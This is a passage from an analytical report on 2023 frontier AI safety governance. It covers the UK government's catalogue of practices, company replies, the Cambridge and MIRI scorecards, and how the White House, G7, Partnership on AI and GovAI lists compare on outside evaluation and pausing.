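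The catalogue also leaves out much of what would make an evaluation an audit in Shevlane and colleagues' sense, which involves judging whether the model is safe to deploy. The evaluators in the catalogue provide evidence that "can inform irreversible decisions around deployment", but the company decides. The company should have a process for responding to the results, and its own scaling policy might require it to stop. But an outside evaluator with full access could find a serious problem and still have no power to delay the release.

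The government wanted evaluators to be independent and to have expertise in subjects ranging from fairness to catastrophic risk. It did not specify who should choose or pay them. If the company does both, it can avoid hiring anyone who has been too critical of it.

### A menu, not a policy

The government described the catalogue as a "snapshot" of promising ideas and a potential "menu" for a very small number of organisations. It was not government policy, and the government said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of measures, because companies were best placed to decide which applied to them. Certain companies already used some of the practices, while researchers and others were only considering the rest. The government warned that some practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable, and that the document would need regular updates.

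A company could therefore ignore any practice without breaking a rule or a promise, unless it had committed to that practice elsewhere. Many of the document's instructions begin with a firm verb, such as "give", "ensure" or "commit", but these verbs describe what the practice involves rather than what a company has to do. The explanations that follow often use "may" or "could", which leaves even the content of the practice open.

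| Subject | Instruction | Softer wording in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitor systems during development and after deployment | New risk assessments "could be carried out" after substantial changes |
| Risk thresholds | Involve outside stakeholders in developing them | Thresholds "may be made public" |
| Accountability | Introduce robust and meaningful mechanisms | These "may include" board approval and named individuals |
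| Independence | Ensure that evaluators are independent | The relationship "could be structured" to limit conflicts of interest |

A company could say it has adopted responsible capability scaling while keeping its thresholds secret, leaving decisions to the product team and assessing each model only at the start. It would clearly have done less than a company that publishes its thresholds, gets its board's approval and repeats its risk assessment whenever it fine-tunes a model. But a reader would struggle to show from the catalogue's softer wording that the first company had failed to follow it. The firmer instructions on accountability would provide a better basis for criticism, although "robust and meaningful" is also open to interpretation.

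In places, the government uses "may" and "could" to express uncertainty rather than to offer companies an option, as when it warns that safeguards "may prove insufficient". It also states some recommendations without hedging. For example, it says companies should release models only after security evaluations that include benchmarks and red teaming.

The government had a practical reason for the cautious wording. According to the press release, nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety, so firm rules might have forced companies to spend money on tests that didn't work. A list of options let the government publish detailed proposals before it knew which would succeed, but nobody could use the list to hold a company to anything it had not promised. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, a professional body for computing that had contributed to the catalogue, said in the press release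 that it "sets a new bar for research and development". That claim is too strong, because companies could choose which parts of the catalogue to follow.

Parts of the catalogue later became voluntary commitments. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a pledge to publish safety frameworks, as OpenAI noted at the time. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) reports what the company had done to fulfil its commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

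### Unproven tests and few auditors

The government acknowledged how much the catalogue relied on methods that did not yet work well. Many important properties of a model had no accepted test, and it was unclear how reliable existing tests were or how well they predicted behaviour. The government thought it unlikely that companies could define a set of observations that would detect all identified risks reliably enough.

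This is a serious problem for responsible capability scaling, which depends on noticing when a model reaches a threshold. In the example with 100 hacking exercises, a model that solves only 20 might solve 55 with better prompting. It might also be dangerous when combined with a tool that nobody included in the test. The company would conclude that it didn't need the safeguards, even though every observer agreed on the score.

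To reduce this risk, the government suggested using wider evidence, such as unexpected findings from open-ended exploration, expert forecasts and information from other companies. It expected companies to bring their tests closer to the objectives behind the thresholds over time. But wider evidence brings back the disagreements that testable thresholds were meant to prevent. If a model passes the agreed test but a red teamer finds something worrying, people may reasonably disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. The catalogue does not explain how a company should decide, although deliberately low thresholds would give it some room for error.

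Few people were also available to carry out independent evaluations. The government called the market for third-party audits "nascent" and predicted that it would grow as more organisations used them. That is plausible, but the catalogue was for a very small number of companies, all of which were free not to hire an auditor, so a firm thinking of training specialists in evaluating frontier models could not count on much business. It would also have had to compete for staff with the AI companies, which, as Anthropic had noted, employed most of the people with the necessary skills.

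Governments were not fully ready either. Many of the practices involve sending information to "relevant government authorities", but the catalogue acknowledges that these might still be under development, which limited what companies could share. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced only the day before its publication that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models.

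### The nine-country poll

The government also published a poll on 27 October and cited it as evidence of international support for the institute and for independent testing. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had commissioned it from the polling company Deltapoll. According to the UK government's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, Deltapoll questioned 10,163 adults online between 9 and 13 October in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The national samples ranged from 1,090 people in the UK to 1,164 in Germany, and Deltapoll weighted the answers to represent each country's adult population.

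Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure that it is safe, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for a government-backed safety institute that would evaluate powerful AI was lower, from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with 62% in the UK. According to the press release, such an institute was the most popular choice in seven of the nine countries when Deltapoll asked who should have overall responsibility for AI safety.

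The Japanese result for the institute is too close to half to call a majority. Even for a random sample of 1,137 people, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly below half. Online polls can also be wrong because the people who take part may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting can't correct. The results for independent testing are much less sensitive to such errors, especially in the UK and Singapore.

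Worry about AI was common, but it doesn't fully explain the demand for testing. In nearly every country, more than half of respondents worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-designed biological weapons and humans losing control of AI. Between 40% (Germany) and 56% (South Korea) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, more respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite, yet Singapore shared the highest level of support for independent testing.

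The question on testing had the same two weaknesses as the GovAI survey's statements. It asked people how far they agreed with a proposal, and it mentioned no cost. The published key findings don't cover the catalogue's more specific proposals, such as risk thresholds, access to models without safeguards, or a pause in training.

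## How companies answered the UK request and how reviewers graded them

On 5 October, weeks before the catalogue came out, Anthropic answered Donelan's letter asking for safety policies, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Google DeepMind (2023) also addressed "the questions in your letter". It counted seven areas where the government counted nine, but its reply covered all nine topics, either in separate sections or combined.

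Inflection replied later than the other six, and neither of the two groups that reviewed the policies before the summit included it. It described its mission as building a personal AI for everyone, and was still putting together a research team to study the psychological risks and benefits of AI companions.

### Answers on capability scaling

Only Anthropic had a finished policy that tied further development to safeguards. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September and credited ARC with the idea. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* summarises these levels for the UK government.

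| Level | Which models belong there |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, but whose help is unreliable or no better than a search engine's; Anthropic put Claude here |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy |
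| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's capabilities advanced beyond the company's ability to follow the safety procedures for that level. It would not have to pause if it finished those procedures in time, which it presented as an incentive to solve safety problems early. But Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, so nobody could tell what would stop the training or release of a model more dangerous than ASL-3.

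OpenAI (2023) was still writing its policy, which it first called a Risk-Informed Development Policy and later the Preparedness Framework. It planned to track cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger. Anthropic addressed this by defining "scaling" to include better algorithms. The finished framework appeared in December and allowed OpenAI to deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

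Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy and asked them to read the two companies' answers together. It also described the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021. The board must approve models above certain capability thresholds before either company deploys them, and GPT-4 was the first model to which this applied. Microsoft didn't say what the thresholds were. They trigger a review, whereas the thresholds in the catalogue trigger particular safeguards. OpenAI noted that the board doesn't decide whether to train a model.

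Google DeepMind was exploring a system of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Before training, staff would place a model in a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check that it wasn't performing much better than predicted. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. The system resembled what the government had in mind, but Google DeepMind had not adopted it and thought existing models were unlikely to need it. The company also did not promise to pause if safeguards were missing.

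Meta offered no thresholds, and it answered one of the government's questions with only "See response above." It pointed to the White House commitments and to the documents it had released with Llama 2, a model that other developers can download. In those documents, Meta sorted the model's risks into criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine.

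Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the six replies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best* and noted that Amazon had no published scaling policy either. By December 2025 all six companies had published one, according to an updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

### Answers on model evaluation

OpenAI gave the most detail about its test results. Red teamers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to build such a weapon, but that the time it saved was a key source of risk. Similar tests of its image generator DALL-E 3 found minimal risk, partly because the pictures were inaccurate and the model refused some requests.

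The GPT-4 result shows how much judgment a written threshold can require. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold also compares a model with search engines, but reasonable people could disagree about whether saving a few hours "substantially" increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic listed outside tests but not their results. Apart from ARC's work, Stanford researchers had run its models through HELM, a collection of standard tests for language models, and the company had hired a contractor to look for misuse relevant to national security. Meta had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but its reply didn't describe the tests. Meta had also submitted the model to a public exercise at the DEFCON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people probed systems from several companies.

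Google DeepMind and Microsoft had more plans than results for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's evaluations of its deployed language models focused on content safety and fairness, and it was developing others for biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation and self-replication. It also warned against relying on evaluations as a failsafe, and said that deciding which score is "safe enough" is a value judgment that someone has to make legitimately.

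Microsoft set up an AI Red Team in 2018, separate from the groups that build its products. The company summarized its reply in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), where it reported that the team had recently helped test Bing Image Creator. It was still building the capacity to bring in outside red teams for powerful models it might train itself. The metrics Microsoft described mostly measured the quality of answers, such as whether they matched their sources.

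Amazon did not commit to third-party audits, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues.

### The Cambridge scorecard

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their review through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Fifteen researchers in AI safety, governance, forecasting and related fields compared the six replies with the 42 practices in the catalogue. They gave a company two points if it met a practice, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. Each total below is the only whole number of points that gives the published percentage after rounding.

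| Company | Score | Points | Grade | What the reviewers praised | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Its published scaling policy | Data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | A dedicated team that handles requests to use data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
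| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Research on risks | Security and misuse |

No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse either, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. Google DeepMind was considering tracking riskier models so that it could roll them back, but the reviewers did not count this as meeting the practice. No company did particularly well on sharing information with governments.

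Every company met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the wording was too broad and suggested tightening it. The replies support them, because companies met the practice with very different contributions to safety. OpenAI planned to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Meta pointed to a programme for testing policy ideas and a network of academic researchers.

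### How far to trust the scores

The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, but that figure is a percentage of the available points. A company with one point for every practice would score 50% without clearly meeting any of them. Judging from its total of 69 points alone, Anthropic could have clearly met as many as 34 practices (81%), or as few as 27 (64%) with another 15 in doubt.

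Small scoring changes could also alter the results. OpenAI was one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and would have tied them if a single "maybe" had been upgraded to "meets". Anthropic would have received a C instead of a B with two fewer points. The gaps between Anthropic, the middle three, Amazon and Meta are at least six points and less likely to depend on one reviewer's judgment.

At least two people independently assigned and checked each score, which protects against one scorer's mistakes or preferences. The reviewers' article doesn't report how often scorers disagreed or how they settled their differences. If two scorers often differed by a point on the same practice, the order of the middle three would mean very little.

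Another problem is that every practice has equal weight, so a company could earn as many points for research on watermarks as for preparing to pause a dangerous training run. The weight of each area also depends on how many practices the UK government divided it into. Capability scaling has seven of the 42 practices, so it counts for a sixth of the total.

The division of points below is invented to illustrate how weights could change the ranking, but it adds up to the published totals.

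| Company | Scaling (out of 14) | Other areas (out of 70) | Equal weights | Scaling counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 55 | 82% | 85% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 57 | 75% | 70% |
| Microsoft | 5 | 58 | 75% | 69% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 54 | 74% | 71% |

Counting scaling twice raises the maximum to 98 points and moves OpenAI from fourth place to second. Counting security twice would probably favour Microsoft over OpenAI, because the reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent and considered OpenAI's slightly weaker than other labs'. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their spreadsheet and invited people to enter different scores, so readers can try such changes themselves.

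The reviewers graded what companies wrote, a more basic problem that better weights would not solve. They thought Anthropic had lost points on data because it assumed the government was asking only about user data, so its low score there may be a poor measure of how it handled training data. A company could also gain points by describing a process that its staff ignored, and the reviewers had no way to check.

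The grades also depended on how the reviewers interpreted the policies. They said Microsoft "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy on scaling, which overlooks Microsoft's account of the Deployment Safety Board. That account might not have earned more points, since Microsoft disclosed neither the thresholds nor the safeguards that would follow. But the reviewers acknowledged that this was a rapid review, completed within days of the policies' publication.

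### From menu to marking scheme

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the catalogue as 42 best practices "that frontier AI companies should be following". The UK government had called it a potential menu and said that best practices did not exist yet. On the web page that collected the companies' replies, the government called the catalogue "a potential list" and an early contribution to the discussion.

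Comparing the replies with the catalogue was reasonable, since the government had published it partly to help people reading the replies. But the reviewers treated its options as requirements by counting each omission as a failure, even though a company may have a good reason to leave a practice out. The scores did not show whether a company had considered a practice and rejected it or had never thought about it.

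This matters most for Meta, which lost many of its points on security and misuse. The reviewers connected those losses with its support for releasing models openly. The catalogue weighs the risks of open release against its benefits and contains no advice against it. A reader who thinks Llama 2 was safe enough to release could accept every individual score and still reject the overall F.

The reviewers graded the companies to encourage a "race to the top", and argued that regulation was necessary to ensure best practices. Companies were free to ignore the UK document, but a public grade gave them a reason to care about it.

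Others also began to treat the catalogue as a standard because they had no stronger official text to use, although the government had not claimed that authority for it. *Responsible Scaling*, a later report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the section on capability scaling as "a list of best practices" and measured Anthropic's policy against it. IAPS considered the section the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source.

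The people involved also overlapped. Jonas Schuett, first author of the GovAI survey, commented on the Cambridge review, and GovAI had contributed to the catalogue the reviewers used as their standard.

### A harsher review from MIRI

Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assessed the same six replies just before the summit. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers smarter-than-human AI a threat to human survival. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares concluded that none of the policies was close to adequate. He would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He had only skimmed the policies, while Gray had read them more closely.

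Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine but objected to responsible scaling. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a company keeps building more capable models until it meets a warning sign. Soares wanted companies to stop by default unless they could show that they really needed to continue. He still thought it was useful for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause.

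Soares also wrote that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing" from the government's requests. That is too strong if he meant outside scrutiny of any kind, because the catalogue recommends that companies give independent evaluators extensive access to their models and that there be external verification of how companies follow their scaling policies. But Soares was commenting on the government's one-sentence summaries of the nine areas, which mention neither.

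Soares proposed a more ambitious check, a panel of independent actuaries (specialists who calculate risks for insurers) who would estimate how much danger each company poses to the world. Their estimates would help decide whether a company could continue. An evaluator with the access described in the catalogue might report that a model can solve 55 of 100 hacking exercises, while the actuaries would have to estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe, taking into account its security, its plans and the behaviour of its staff. Soares was right on the narrower point that the catalogue gives no outside body this task, though nobody had a reliable way to make such estimates.

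Soares also wanted governments to plan for the possibility that leading companies stop because they cannot proceed safely while smaller groups are close behind, but the catalogue contains no such plan.

### Similar rankings, different pass marks

Despite the gap between a B and an F, the reviewers broadly agreed on which companies had the better policies.

| Reviewers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
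| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Anthropic; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI roughly level; Amazon; Meta |
| Soares | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google DeepMind; Microsoft; Amazon; Meta |
| Gray | OpenAI and Anthropic roughly level; Google DeepMind; Microsoft; Amazon; Meta |

The six companies form 15 pairs. The Cambridge scores put 12 of these in a clear order, and the other three, all among the middle companies, were almost tied. Soares agreed with the order of all 12. Gray agreed on 11 and considered Anthropic and OpenAI about equal.

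This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All the reviewers read the same documents, and Soares and Gray had also seen the Cambridge results and influenced each other. Soares at first placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind, but changed his mind after Gray argued that Google DeepMind was considering catastrophic risks while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks. Gray was wrong about the biological risks, because Microsoft had promised that outside red teams would test for dangerous capabilities related to biosecurity. But the mention is brief, and Gray may still have been right about what Microsoft was focusing on.

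A ranking doesn't show how good a policy has to be. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored each reply by how well it matched the catalogue, so a complete match would have earned 100%. MIRI asked whether a company's policy would keep the risk to humanity acceptable. Soares believed any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI was too dangerous, so he would have failed a company with all 84 points if it kept making such progress.

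The disagreement over adequacy is mainly about whether companies can make increasingly capable AI safe by adding safeguards as they go. Anthropic assumes in its policy that they can, at least for the next level, and that models from one level can help develop safety measures for the next. Soares expected that anyone who looked carefully would eventually find that current methods cannot be made safe for superintelligence. Neither the companies' replies nor the catalogue contains evidence that could settle this.

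Gray doubted that the replies could be used to evaluate even the companies in a meaningful way. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he saw little to learn from the difference. He thought reviewers would also have to look at companies' track records and other statements.

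## What the 2023 lists share and where they differ

Two more lists of recommended practices appeared within days of the UK catalogue. The nonprofit Partnership on AI released guidance for developers on 24 October 2023, and the G7, a group of seven large democracies, released a code of conduct on 30 October (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Including the GovAI survey and the White House commitments, five lists appeared in about six months. All five call for outsiders to test models, but they differ on when a company should stop, whom it should inform, and whether the same care applies to models that only its own staff use.

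### The G7 code

Governments wrote the G7 code, which names no individual authors. Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, started the work as the Hiroshima Process. In a joint statement, the G7 leaders (2023) credited their ministers with the groundwork and promised to review the code as the technology changed.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven voluntary actions. The first calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red teaming. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a model's lifecycle, particularly before release. To support this testing, developers should try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable. The code doesn't specify what access external testers should have or what result should delay a release.

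The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they design tests. These include all five topics in the White House's commitment on red teaming, plus threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or community. The G7 also added nuclear weapons to the White House's list of weapons and extended the entry on self-replication to cover models that train other models. But developers have to consider these risks only "as appropriate".

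Eight of the eleven actions correspond to the eight White House commitments. The other three concern risk management policies, technical standards, and the handling of training data, personal data and intellectual property. The governments also promised to propose ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics, media organisations and civil society groups, drew up its guidance over a year of meetings and workshops. In July its board also consulted experts in fields such as civil rights and labour, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023).

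The first edition of *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) has 22 guidelines. On outside evaluation, it recommends that developers "complement internal testing through model access to third-party researchers", use red teams before release, and responsibly disclose what the teams find.

On the guidance's website, a developer chooses from three levels of model capability and four kinds of release, and receives a list of the guidelines that apply. "Baseline" practices are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices go further.

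The website, also called *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, sets out the minimum for a frontier model that customers can use only through a controlled interface. The company should give outside evaluators enough access, computing resources and time before release, and should consult independent third parties to audit the model. This wording is from July 2026 and may differ from the first version.

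The minimum is lower for a frontier model in closed development, which only the company and a few outside testers can use. The guideline on external evaluation does not apply, and commissioning independent experts for red teaming is optional. A company could therefore meet the minimum without an independent evaluation until it prepared to release the model.

Partnership on AI also uses "frontier" more narrowly than the UK government did. Its top level is mainly for models that go well beyond the current state of the art. Its website lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the level below. A model can also qualify for the top level in other ways, for instance if its developer lets it take actions in the outside world.

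After public comment, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extended the advice to companies that adapt or host models or build applications with them. It placed particular emphasis on open models.

### Seven practices in five lists

In the table below, "firm" means an instruction to developers, although none of the five lists is legally binding. "Option" means softer wording, such as "consider", "might" or "as appropriate". The survey statements used in the table are all firm, so the first column also gives their mean agreement on the scale from -2 to 2.

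| Practice | Schuett and colleagues | White House, July 2023 | UK government | G7 | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Firm (1.9) | Firm, but only as testing | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Firm (1.9) | Firm, through red teaming | Firm | Option | Firm |
| Outside evaluation | Firm (1.8) | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Pausing | Firm (1.6) | Absent | Firm, but only to prepare for it | Absent | Firm for released models, absent for training |
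| Informing governments | Firm, before release (0.9) | Firm, about risks in general | Firm, from before training onwards | Option | Firm for critical incidents |
| Safeguards for internal deployment | Firm (1.0) | Absent | Option | Absent | Absent |
| Limits on open release of weights | Firm (1.3) | Absent | Option | Absent | Firm |

Some of these marks are matters of judgment. The UK government called its whole catalogue a potential menu, so a stricter reader could mark every UK entry as an option. On open release, Partnership on AI advises frontier developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". The wording is mild, but the advice is addressed to all of them and not offered as one option among several.

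Partnership on AI's guidance doesn't treat employees' everyday use of a model as a deployment. Its guidance for closed development does include internal tests, which could also justify a more favorable mark for internal deployment, but those tests prepare a model for possible release.

The advice on open release affected fewer companies than the table suggests. The website listed Llama as an example of a model below the frontier level, so Meta could release it openly and still follow the guidance. In a press release from Partnership on AI (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, called the guidance one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models openly. The Cambridge reviewers gave Meta's own safety policy an F days later.

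### Scrutiny without a veto

Agreement is strongest in the first three rows, where 14 of the 15 entries are firm. All seven "absent" entries are in the other four rows. This may be because support weakens when a practice would let outsiders delay or stop a release.

The lists may agree so widely on outside evaluation because it takes little control away from companies. The texts partly fit this explanation, because none of them gave an outside evaluator or a government the power to stop a release. The UK government, the G7 and Partnership on AI all left that decision to the company. The G7 wanted tests to "inform action", and Partnership on AI told developers to adapt their deployment plans to what they learned.

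Partnership on AI comes closest to giving outsiders an early say. Among its optional practices, it suggests that a developer write a "safety case", a document explaining why a frontier model is safe enough to develop, and let independent experts review its testing plans. The UK government wanted companies to send a similar justification to government authorities before training, but did not ask them to wait for approval.

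The survey's scores fit better with a preference for scrutiny that a company can control than with a wish to avoid delay. Respondents supported pausing development much more strongly (1.6) than notifying a government before release (0.9), even though notification need not delay anything.

Giving independent researchers API access to models already on the market scored 1.2, well below commissioning an audit, even though these researchers could not have delayed a release. As with scrutiny by rival labs, Schuett and colleagues found more support among lab staff (1.4) than among academics (1.0) or people from civil society (0.8), but the differences were not statistically significant.

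Outsiders have no direct role in the last two rows, because a company decides for itself whether to let staff use a new model and whether to publish its weights. Even so, both rows are empty for the White House and the G7. Across the table, agreement is weaker on practices that would restrict what a company does with a model, whether or not they involve outsiders.

The way each group produced its list may explain much of the difference between them. The White House needed companies to sign its text, and the G7 needed a text that governments with different approaches to regulation could accept. GovAI's researchers could include any practice they wanted to ask about. The UK government could include pausing because nobody had to agree to it. A practice might therefore be missing because someone objected during negotiations, because the list had a narrower purpose, or because it was overlooked,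 and the published texts don't show which.

The G7 code includes one very broad prohibition, that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this is stricter than a temporary pause, but the code has no test for when a risk becomes substantial, so a company could accept the prohibition and never conclude that it applied.

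### Are the lists independent evidence?

The five groups that said outsiders should test models used each other's work and consulted many of the same people. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of broad support than it would be if they had reached that conclusion independently.

| Earlier work | Later work | Documented connection |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | UK catalogue | Six of the nine processes come from the commitments |
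| White House commitments | G7 code | Inflection, which signed the commitments, said the code builds on them |
| GovAI survey | UK catalogue | The government thanked GovAI for contributing |
| GovAI survey | Partnership on AI's guidance | The Partnership consulted people affiliated with GovAI, and survey co-author Markus Anderljung sat on its working group |
| GovAI survey | Cambridge review of company policies | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the review's first author, had answered the survey, and survey authors Lennart Heim and Jonas Schuett commented on the review |

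Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* links the White House and G7 lists, and the overlap in their contents supports this. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa called the wider package of G7 documents "a promising signal of international alignment". Seven governments accepted the same text, which is a diplomatic achievement, but it is weaker evidence that they reached the same conclusions separately, because much of the code resembles promises that American companies had made three months earlier.

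Two other organisations that contributed to the UK catalogue also had staff among the survey's named respondents: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Jess Whittlestone and James Ginns) and RAND (Jason Matheny). The UK government thanked these organisations without naming their staff, so there is no evidence that these three contributed personally. It did name four Oxford academics, but none of them is among the survey's named respondents. The catalogue also cites a paper on frontier AI regulation led by Anderljung.

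The companies had even more chances to influence the lists. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the White House commitments and saw the UK catalogue before publication. People affiliated with each of the five also advised Partnership on AI, and about half of the survey's respondents worked at AGI labs. Part of the agreement across these lists that companies should commission outside tests therefore comes from the same companies supporting the idea several times.

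Some overlap among the experts was hard to avoid, because in 2023 few people had tested a frontier model or studied how to govern one. A government that refused advice from anyone involved in an earlier list would have lost much of the available expertise. Commenting on a draft also doesn't give someone control over it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues disclosed the help they received and published their scores, so readers could check whether the connections had affected the results.

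This reply addresses any suggestion of impropriety, but it doesn't make the lists independent. If an expert gives the same honest advice to GovAI, the UK government and Partnership on AI, three documents will contain one person's opinion. All three may then omit a danger which that person overlooked.

The differences between the lists are more informative. Several of the guidelines from Partnership on AI cover matters that none of the survey's 50 statements addresses directly:

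- human rights assessments;
- environmental effects;
- the treatment of workers, including those who label training data;
- severe effects on the labour market.

A wider group of advisers produced a noticeably different list that still included external evaluation and red teaming. This is modest evidence that support for outside testing extended beyond specialists in AGI safety. The evidence would be stronger if the advisers had not included GovAI and the leading AI companies.

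### Whose risks came first

On the day the G7 published its code, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the Bletchley summit was a missed opportunity. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, academics, and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

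They objected that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". In their view, the event concentrated on remote risks from frontier systems while the companies that built those systems helped to shape the rules. The organisers said they had invited only 100 people because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, but this does not explain whom the government chose.

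The signatories were writing about the summit, but their criticism also applies to most of the lists. They gave examples of people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited methods to predict crime. Many such systems are much simpler than a frontier model, so none of the practices in the table would affect them. Even where an employer uses a frontier model, tests before release can reveal bias but can't settle whether the employer should use the model to choose whom to dismiss, or how a worker could appeal.

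The White House and G7 texts both cover discrimination and privacy, and the UK government wanted companies to test for bias and consult people whom their models might affect. Both the White House and G7 lists of risks to test for put weapons first and discrimination near the end, but the order may mean little. The survey measured support more directly, and notifying people whom a model will harm was among its five lowest-rated practices. Respondents from civil society supported it more strongly (1.3) than academics or lab staff did (0.8 each).

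A defender of the catalogue could say that the UK government wrote it for a handful of companies and had addressed AI more widely in a white paper that March. It is reasonable for a list for frontier developers to leave out other problems with AI if those problems receive similar attention elsewhere. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group doubted that they did, telling Cantwell-Corn that UK public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale".

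The government gave civil society some role in the UK catalogue. The contributors included the Alan Turing Institute, BCS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. People associated with the first two also signed the open letter. No trade union is listed as a contributor. The letter's signatories described civil society's role in the summit as "selective and limited", and that description also fits its role in the catalogue.

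Researchers also disagreed about which risks deserved priority. Madhulika Srikumar, who led Partnership on AI's safety work, said its guidance bridged "different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". Schuett and colleagues accepted that their own process should become more inclusive, and recommended participatory methods and surveys of the public.

Testing frontier models can be compatible with dealing with present harms. The letter's signatories argued that tackling today's problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on a Partnership steering committee, supported its guidance as a critical contribution while calling for urgent regulation of the harms automated systems had already caused.

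## Later surveys that asked which practices work

The GovAI survey covered what AGI labs should do, but not whether audits or risk assessments would prevent any particular harm. In December 2024, another group of researchers published a survey of 76 experts on 27 mitigations, or measures that reduce a risk, for general-purpose AI. They had collected the mitigations from the literature.

The researchers chose people for their influential publications, leading roles in professional organisations or participation in major AI conferences, and aimed for a spread of regions and institutions. Some respondents worked on AI safety, and others specialised in the survey's four risk areas: critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Respondents judged whether each measure would be effective and technically feasible, and chose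 the combination they preferred.

### How the practices ranked

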